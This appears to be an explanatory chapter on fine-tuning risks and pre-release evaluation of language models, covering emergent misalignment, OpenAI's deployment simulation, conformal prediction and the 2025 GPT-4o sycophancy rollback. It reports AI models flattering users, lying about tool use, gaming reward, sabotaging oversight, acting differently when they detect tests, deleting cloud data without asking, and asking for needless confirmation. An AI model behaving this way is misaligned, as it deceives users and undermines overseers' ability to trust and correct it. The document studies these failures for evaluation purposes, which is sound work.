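Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In the control, training on correct answers in the same fields did not produce the effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also produced it, so the model doesn't need to copy another model's bad text.

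*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports misalignment rates for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained it on 5,400 examples from one field at a time, then asked it each of 24 general questions many times. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model classed as coherent but misaligned.

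| Training data | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Correct answers | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Flawed answers | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| Flawed answers plus 5% general data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Flawed answers plus 5% selected general data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| Flawed answers with a KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 |

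Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. But fine-tuning on flawed legal, medical and security advice clearly had a large effect, and fine-tuning on correct advice did not.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes another control, a version of Betley and colleagues' experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a class. Models trained on it still wrote insecure code at similar rates, but did not become broadly misaligned under ordinary testing. What a model learns therefore depends on both the code and what the answers imply about the assistant.

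Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into features and looked for those whose activity increased most after training on bad answers. One was normally active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning can apparently fit bad answers easily by making a villainous character more prominent.

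Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability instead of misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, trained models on unusual but harmless preferences and classed 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers as misaligned. That is about the same as the 4.01% for insecure code in the table, so low single-digit rates are weak evidence of malice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

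### How little good data repairs it

Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, secure code had reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice had reduced it to 0.5%. That is 140 good examples, compared with the 6,000 bad ones that caused the misalignment. However, some misaligned behaviours in a broader test had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

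The repair may also be shallower than these scores suggest. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research showing that mixing in good data, or training on it afterwards, can leave misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In the classroom experiment, too, telling the trained model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back some misaligned answers.

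### Ordinary logs contain fewer errors

Production logs are mostly harmless, so an ordinary company faces less risk than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers and saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. If 5% of the answers in a support assistant's logs are wrong, that is well below either level. With natural human-written data, they found broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

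Even a small share of errors may still be unsafe. The feature linked to questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Subtle errors, which are the most likely to survive in a company's logs, also caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A company that trains mainly on logged failures and writes many of the corrections badly could reach 25% bad data without noticing.

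Models can also learn bad habits from rewards. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though they found no broad misalignment. This is a reason to fix reward hacks like those at T-Tech and Cursor promptly, even when the immediate harm is small.

For most operators, weaker refusals are the more likely problem, because good data can cause them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two 7-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths, sentiment or code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless examples substantially weakened refusals. Even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, the model complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation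 Consistency* (2025), earlier work found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most harm. Company documents are full of lists and bullet points, and screening them for offensive content would not help.

### What limits the damage

Mixing other data into fine-tuning is the best-supported way to limit forgetting. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), ordinary training on a new coding task reduced accuracy on an old one from 100% to 5.43%. Including old examples kept it at 97.83% and slightly improved accuracy on the new task. On a stricter test of the old task, accuracy was 3.65% without the old examples and 73.96% with them, so the protection was large but incomplete.

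General data also works when the operator has no old examples. T-Tech's general training data was mostly of this kind, but Kaczér and colleagues added only 5% general data, which cut misalignment by 78% to 95% in the table above. Random general data made some answers less coherent. The team avoided most of this by selecting examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did, then removing refusals.

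A KL penalty worked about as well against misalignment, but it can prevent legitimate learning. Kaczér and colleagues gave the model algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. The model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% to 1% when trained with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. It is therefore a reasonable choice for most companies, but not for one whose private conventions contradict common usage.

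Limiting how much the weights change looks less promising. Kaczér and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which didn't prevent misalignment. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and found no difference that would have warned of severe forgetting. But a lower learning rate does help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that it removed 76.5% of misalignment while keeping 97.7% of task performance. The operator still has to test the fine-tuned model to know whether the rate is low enough.

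### Testing behaviour that nobody trained

The regression tests that companies run before release usually check requests from their own logs. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that companies could add a few unrelated tests with little extra work. They used the science task to choose three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, those three tests led to the same training settings as the full set of nine. Most of the losses appeared when the model had to write code, solve problems or follow instructions, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss most of the damage.

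Detecting rare failures requires testing many answers. If a tuned model gives a malicious answer to 1% of questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data, a test with 44 independent answers has a 64% chance of finding no malicious ones (0.99⁴⁴). With 300 answers, the chance falls to 5%. An operator can sample several answers to each question but also needs varied questions, because a model may fail on only a few subjects.

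The prompt also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of ordinary test questions, and to 64.1% when each question was placed in a classroom setting. When the models had generated the insecure training code themselves, the rates were 28.7% and 44.5%. An operator should ask unrelated questions both on their own and inside the prompts and document formats used in training. For a support assistant, that could mean asking for medical advice in the middle of a billing conversation.

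## Predicting failures from real traffic before release

An operator can use its logs to test a model as well as to train one. The company with the support assistant could give last month's customer questions to a new version and have someone grade the answers. This would make its evaluation cover more of what customers ask, though it wouldn't change the model's quality, and the company could decide whether to release the new version before any customer sees it.

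OpenAI has tried to predict failures before release using more than a million ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release. The method usually predicted large changes in misbehaviour when they occurred. But for GPT-5.4, the main test, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

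### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation works as follows:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the current model's reply.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the team adds any important ones to its list.
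5. A language model grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it won't capture changes in the follow-up questions people ask because of a new model's manner. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

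They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's output. They included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. A failure that occurs mainly when people upload documents could therefore be common in use but missing from the forecast.

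Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classed only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. This matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail more often in use than the test suggests.

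### Large changes were easier to predict

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing test did so in 7 (54%).

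That lead slightly overstates simulation's advantage. The two methods gave different results in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. But three of those five involved extremism, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so the difficult-prompt test predicted no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without those three, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

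Tests on difficult prompts can mislead because a model may get worse at hard cases while getting better at ordinary ones. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Over 60 category-release pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

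The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will get a high correlation. On a logarithmic scale, the published GPT-5.4 rates correlate almost as well with GPT-5.2's old rates (0.87) as with the forecasts (0.88).

### When the old rates were just as good

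Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues planned a formal test of whether the forecasts or GPT-5.2's rates would be closer to them. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on the planned average (*p* = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
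|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate and would have shown OpenAI before release that the problem was about to triple. The forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An operator can't choose to trust the forecasts only for the categories that change that much, because it doesn't learn which ones those are until after release.

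The simulation's forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, occurring at 21 times the forecast rate. In 200,000 conversations, the forecast rate would mean three or four cases and the real rate about 70, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

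Williams and colleagues found after the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, that the same method would have discovered the behaviour before release. They consider this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. Still, finding a new kind of failure takes only a few clear examples, so a simulation can do this well even when its estimates of failure rates are badly wrong.

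The timing of the forecasts also weakens them slightly as evidence. The team registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before anyone had looked at the real results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes. One was GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had recorded as 74 instead of 267.7. That error had made the old rates seem a worse guide than they were. The team reports all of this, and the corrections made their own method look worse.

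The same grader checks both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison also can't reveal errors the grader makes in both. If it misses half the harassment in each set, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast. People need to check a sample of the replies the grader passed, as well as those it flagged.

### Changed traffic or an unrealistic replay

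A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce real conditions. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Let *a* be its rate of some misbehaviour when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, *b* its rate when it replays its own, and *c* its real rate. Then

*a*/*c* = (*a*/*b*) × (*b*/*c*)

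The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed traffic, because only the traffic differs. The second measures how unrealistic the replay is, because the traffic is the same. If the three rates were 20, 15 and 30 per 100,000, changed traffic would raise the forecast by a third and the unrealistic replay would halve it. The two errors would partly cancel, leaving the forecast a third too low.

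The unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the live service's. They have since fixed this difference.

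Tools are harder to handle because a web search gives different results a month later, and an agent may need files that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

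To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The team had improved the simulator by testing it repeatedly against this kind of judge, so another judge might be better at telling them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a newer judge picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time for a later model.

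That document also describes a better way to use the simulation, which is to compare two models. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, replay the same conversations and compared their simulated rates, so that flaws in the replay would affect both models and partly cancel. For coding work inside the company, the comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. It released the model anyway, noting that such actions were still rare and that users should supervise long coding tasks. The forecast gave OpenAI and its customers a useful warning but did not make the model less likely to delete data.

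Changes in traffic still cause some error, which using recent conversations may reduce. A single model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than it differed from the next model's, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. An organisation with no logs can start from public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not good enough to decide a release by itself.

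### What zero failures can rule out

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

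*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, an operator that sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.003%, it needs 3/0.00003 = 100,000 cases without a failure.

If the grader catches only a share *s* of failures, a test detects them at a rate of *sp* rather than the true failure rate *p*, so the number of cases needed rises to 3/(*sp*). At *s* = 0.7, ruling out a failure rate of 0.003% takes about 143,000 cases. The cases must also be independent, which logged requests often aren't. T-Tech's template-aware sampling is one way to avoid filling a test with near-copies of the same request.

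When failures are this rare, wrong flags can also outnumber them. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 good answers will flag about ten good answers in a sample of 100,000, alongside three real failures, but people can read all of them in an afternoon.

Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none at a rate above 0.00286%, which is an average of 20 cases in 700,000 conversations. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. Their limit is more cautious because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds at once.

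### Comparing two versions takes more cases

An operator choosing between two versions has to measure a difference, which usually takes many more cases than checking that a single version is acceptable. Suppose the old version fails at rate *p*₁ and the new one at rate *p*₂, and the operator tests each on *n* separate requests. The standard error of the measured difference is

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

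At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For failure rates of 2% and 1.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each version needs about 10,800 cases.

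| Failure rates of the two versions | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.07% and 0.05% | 235,000 |
| 0.002% and 0.001% | 2.4 million |

The third row shows OpenAI's forecast rates of disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Few companies could collect that much graded traffic. A company with 500 test cases can detect a drop in its failure rate from 10% to 5%, but it has little chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5%, even though that would spare a quarter of the customers who now get a wrong answer.

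Replaying the same requests with both versions can greatly reduce the number of requests needed, because those that both versions fail or both get right don't help measure the difference between them. Suppose both versions fail on 1.3% of requests, only the old one fails on 0.7%, and only the new one fails on 0.2%. The failure rates are again 2% and 1.5%, but about 2,800 requests are now enough if the operator analyses the answers in pairs. A live A/B test can't produce these pairs because each user sees only one version.

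Checking many categories creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't there. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, about two out of 20 unchanged categories would be wrongly flagged as changed.

### Rare and severe failures

Rare situations are as rare in a representative sample as they are in real traffic. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. On a platform as busy as T-Tech's, with 116 million requests a month on one model, it would happen about twelve times a month. Twelve badly formatted replies hardly matter, but if the failure deletes a customer's records each time, the company needs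 another way to find it.

When the operator knows which situations are dangerous, it can test them more often than they occur in traffic, then weight each situation's failure rate by its share of traffic. Suppose bereavement requests make up 0.1% of the support assistant's traffic. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten. If the company tests 1,000 of them from its logs and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on their failure rate, so they add at most 0.0003 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample would need about a million requests to set the same limit.

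Predicting failures from real traffic works only for dangers that somebody has thought of and that have already appeared in the logs. Old conversations also contain no requests for abilities that the old model didn't have. Deliberate attacks and difficult prompts are still necessary to test for failures that the logs miss, but they can show only that a severe failure is possible, not how often it will happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its own tests of difficult cases involving teenagers have this limit.

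In the same document, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if a kind of failure never appeared in those tasks, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 18,000. Six days after publishing the document, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

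### Keeping test traffic out of training

The same logged requests can't be used for both training and a fair test, because the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose the support assistant is trained on 5,000 corrected conversations and then answers 99% of them correctly but only 94% of next month's questions. If the operator tested it on the old conversations, they would expect it to fail on 1% of new questions, but it would fail on 6%.

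Splitting the logs by date is usually better than splitting them at random, which may put nearly identical requests in both halves. If the company trains on September's traffic and tests on October's, old questions will appear in the test about as often as customers still ask them. Removing every near-duplicate from the test would underrepresent repeated questions if customers keep asking the same things. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because choosing the best of several checkpoints on it inflates the chosen checkpoint's score.

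In one set of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to attack, half of the attacking prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Williams and colleagues do not say whether they similarly kept the replayed conversations out of the new models' training. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so some may have been used in training, which would tend to make the forecasts too optimistic.

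### Results for one configuration may not hold for another

An operator can invalidate a good test without changing the model's weights or seeing any change in its traffic. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this for a method with a mathematical guarantee.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and aims to include the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a common version, the operator takes questions with known answers, records the probability the model gave to each correct answer, and finds the cutoff that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. The chosen rate is guaranteed if the new questions and the model's probabilities are statistically similar to those used to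 set the cutoff.

Those probabilities depend on settings that operators often change after testing. One is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. If the model gives answer *y* a raw score of *z*ᵧ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵧ/*T*). Another such setting is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

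Suppose a model gives three answers accurate probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. If the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 25%, it contains the first two answers and includes the correct one 80% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 66%, 24% and 11% after rounding. Only the first answer now reaches the cutoff, so the set includes the correct answer 50% of the time. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, and its first choice is right as often as before.

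Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models in twelve configurations, combining three levels of quantization with four temperatures. They fixed one configuration for use (4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5) and set the cutoff under each of the twelve in turn, always aiming for the set to include the correct answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did, averaged over the models.

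| Test | Cutoff set under the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text by subject) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a mismatch raised the average rate of missing the correct answer from about 10% to 36% at a temperature of 0.5, the most sensitive setting. Averaged over all four temperatures, the miss rate with mismatched cutoffs was 15.8%. The effect was smaller on the other tests, and on one of them, about choosing actions on a phone, the average stayed within a few points of the target. These are small models choosing from fixed lists of answers, so the results don't show how much a large assistant's written replies would suffer, but they do show that a guarantee can fail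 badly after a change that many engineers would consider routine.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its forecasts. A difference in the software that generated the replies probably caused many of the largest errors, even though the model was the same. By the time OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. An operator should therefore store each result with the exact weights, prompt, documents, tools, temperature, quantization and grader used, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

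For operators that can't predict their settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried calculating a cutoff for every configuration the operator might use and keeping the most cautious one. This restored the 90% target in nearly every case, but the sets contained more answers, leaving more for a person to check. An operator that controls its own settings can avoid the larger sets by calculating a new cutoff each time it changes them, which requires some questions with known answers but no training.

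## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but the company did not yet have a way to forecast misbehaviour from real conversations. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything they told it. Within days, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and then restored the previous model.

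Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, often through flattery or agreement. Besides complimenting people, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

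### How the rewards came to favour flattery

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user).

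OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the main reward signal scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. The new ratings signal favours the flattering reply by 0.12, and another change favours it by a further 0.12. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads by 0.08. With both, its lead is

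0.20 − 0.12 − 0.12 = −0.04

and training now makes flattery more likely. Engineers who tried each change separately would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI did also evaluate the combined model, however, so separate trials can't fully explain how it missed the problem.

Ratings, like accepted suggestions in a code editor, are tempting to use as a reward because they are plentiful and come from real use. But someone who takes bad advice about a marriage or a business may not find out for months, whereas code that doesn't work often fails within the hour. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

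### Good results on tests of other things

Before release, the new model generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

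OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its quantitative results than to the staff's vague unease and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

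A good test result is reassuring only if a faulty model would have been less likely to get it. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could score as high as a better model, or higher, in an A/B test based on user ratings. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that an update is sycophantic, and that a harmless update has an 80% chance of pleasing users in the test while a sycophantic one has a 90% chance. A good result should then raise the company's estimate that the update is sycophantic to about 11%.

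Suppose testers feel uneasy about 10% of harmless updates and 50% of sycophantic ones, regardless of the A/B result. If they feel uneasy about an update, the probability that it is sycophantic rises from 11% to 38%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few people's impressions can be better evidence than thousands of ratings. As with Cursor's Composer, the ratings were also a poor independent check on the training because it had used the same kind of feedback.

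This doesn't mean testers should always have a veto. In this example, 62% of the updates that pleased users but worried testers would have been fine. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check. He adds that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. A short delay would have been a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could have had the model grade the same essays twice, once as the user's own work and once as somebody else's, and checked whether it gave the user higher marks.

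### What outsiders could verify

People outside OpenAI could see the flattering replies, which users posted, and the system prompts, which someone extracted from ChatGPT. They couldn't see the reward signals, the A/B results or the testers' comments, so they have to rely on OpenAI's description of these. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, and OpenAI words it cautiously. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the ratings by training the same update without them, much as T-Tech trained a model without company data, but neither account reports such a comparison.

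OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin initially wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an antidote. Willison (2025) compared the leaked prompts from before and after the fix. The old one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase, though an obvious suspect, was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt, with its instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", was a temporary workaround. The early explanation could easily mislead outsiders because changing a prompt can reduce a fault that the prompt didn't cause.

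### The prompt first, then the weights

| Date in 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and OpenAI begins two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous model |
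| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration, which takes about 24 hours, is complete, and OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

OpenAI doesn't give exact times, but the prompt change came between three and four days after the release began, and between two and three days after the update reached all users. OpenAI says the new prompt quickly removed much of the harm but doesn't say how it measured this. The rollback took a full day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

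The prompt and the weights were two of several control surfaces OpenAI could have used:

| Control | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Changed the same night | Discourages flattery, but leaves the trained tendency in place | Could make the model colder in conversations that were fine |
| Previous weights | About 24 hours | Removes everything the update added | Also loses the update's improvements |
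| New training with different rewards | Slowest, since the result needs testing again | Could remove the flattery and keep the improvements | Could introduce another unknown fault |
| Users' own custom instructions | Immediate for each user | Each person can ask for candour | Helps only people who have noticed the problem |

Changing the prompt first was sensible because OpenAI could do it before understanding the cause. Restoring the old weights also required no diagnosis, and it was more dependable because OpenAI was already familiar with the old model's behaviour.

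The old model may also have been too sycophantic, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). If he meant "couple" literally, going back one version left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI describes the restored version only as more balanced.

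### How completely each change can be undone

Restoring a saved copy of a model's full weights gives back exactly the same numbers, but in a large service some users will get the new version and others the old one during the switch.

**A separate adapter.** Switching it off is enough, because the base weights never changed.

Merging an adapter adds its contribution to the base weights and saves the result as a single set. This need not change the model's answers. In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026), a model with a separate adapter and its merged version gave identical answers on every test. But merging makes it harder to recover the original weights. An operator that has kept a copy of the adapter could subtract its contribution, but rounding may make the result inexact. Suppose a base weight is 0.0123, the adapter adds 0.2, and the computer stores three significant digits.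 The merged weight is 0.212 instead of 0.2123, and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.0120 instead of 0.0123. Keeping the original file is much safer.

Later training can also build on the merge. One of the Tajik models has an adapter on top of a merged model, so removing that adapter restores the merged version, not the original Qwen3-8B.

Engineers often rewrite prompts and thresholds for a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure used at the company Tursio: run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tasks pass. The first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. If the company then restored only the old weights, it would be running them with prompts written for another model.

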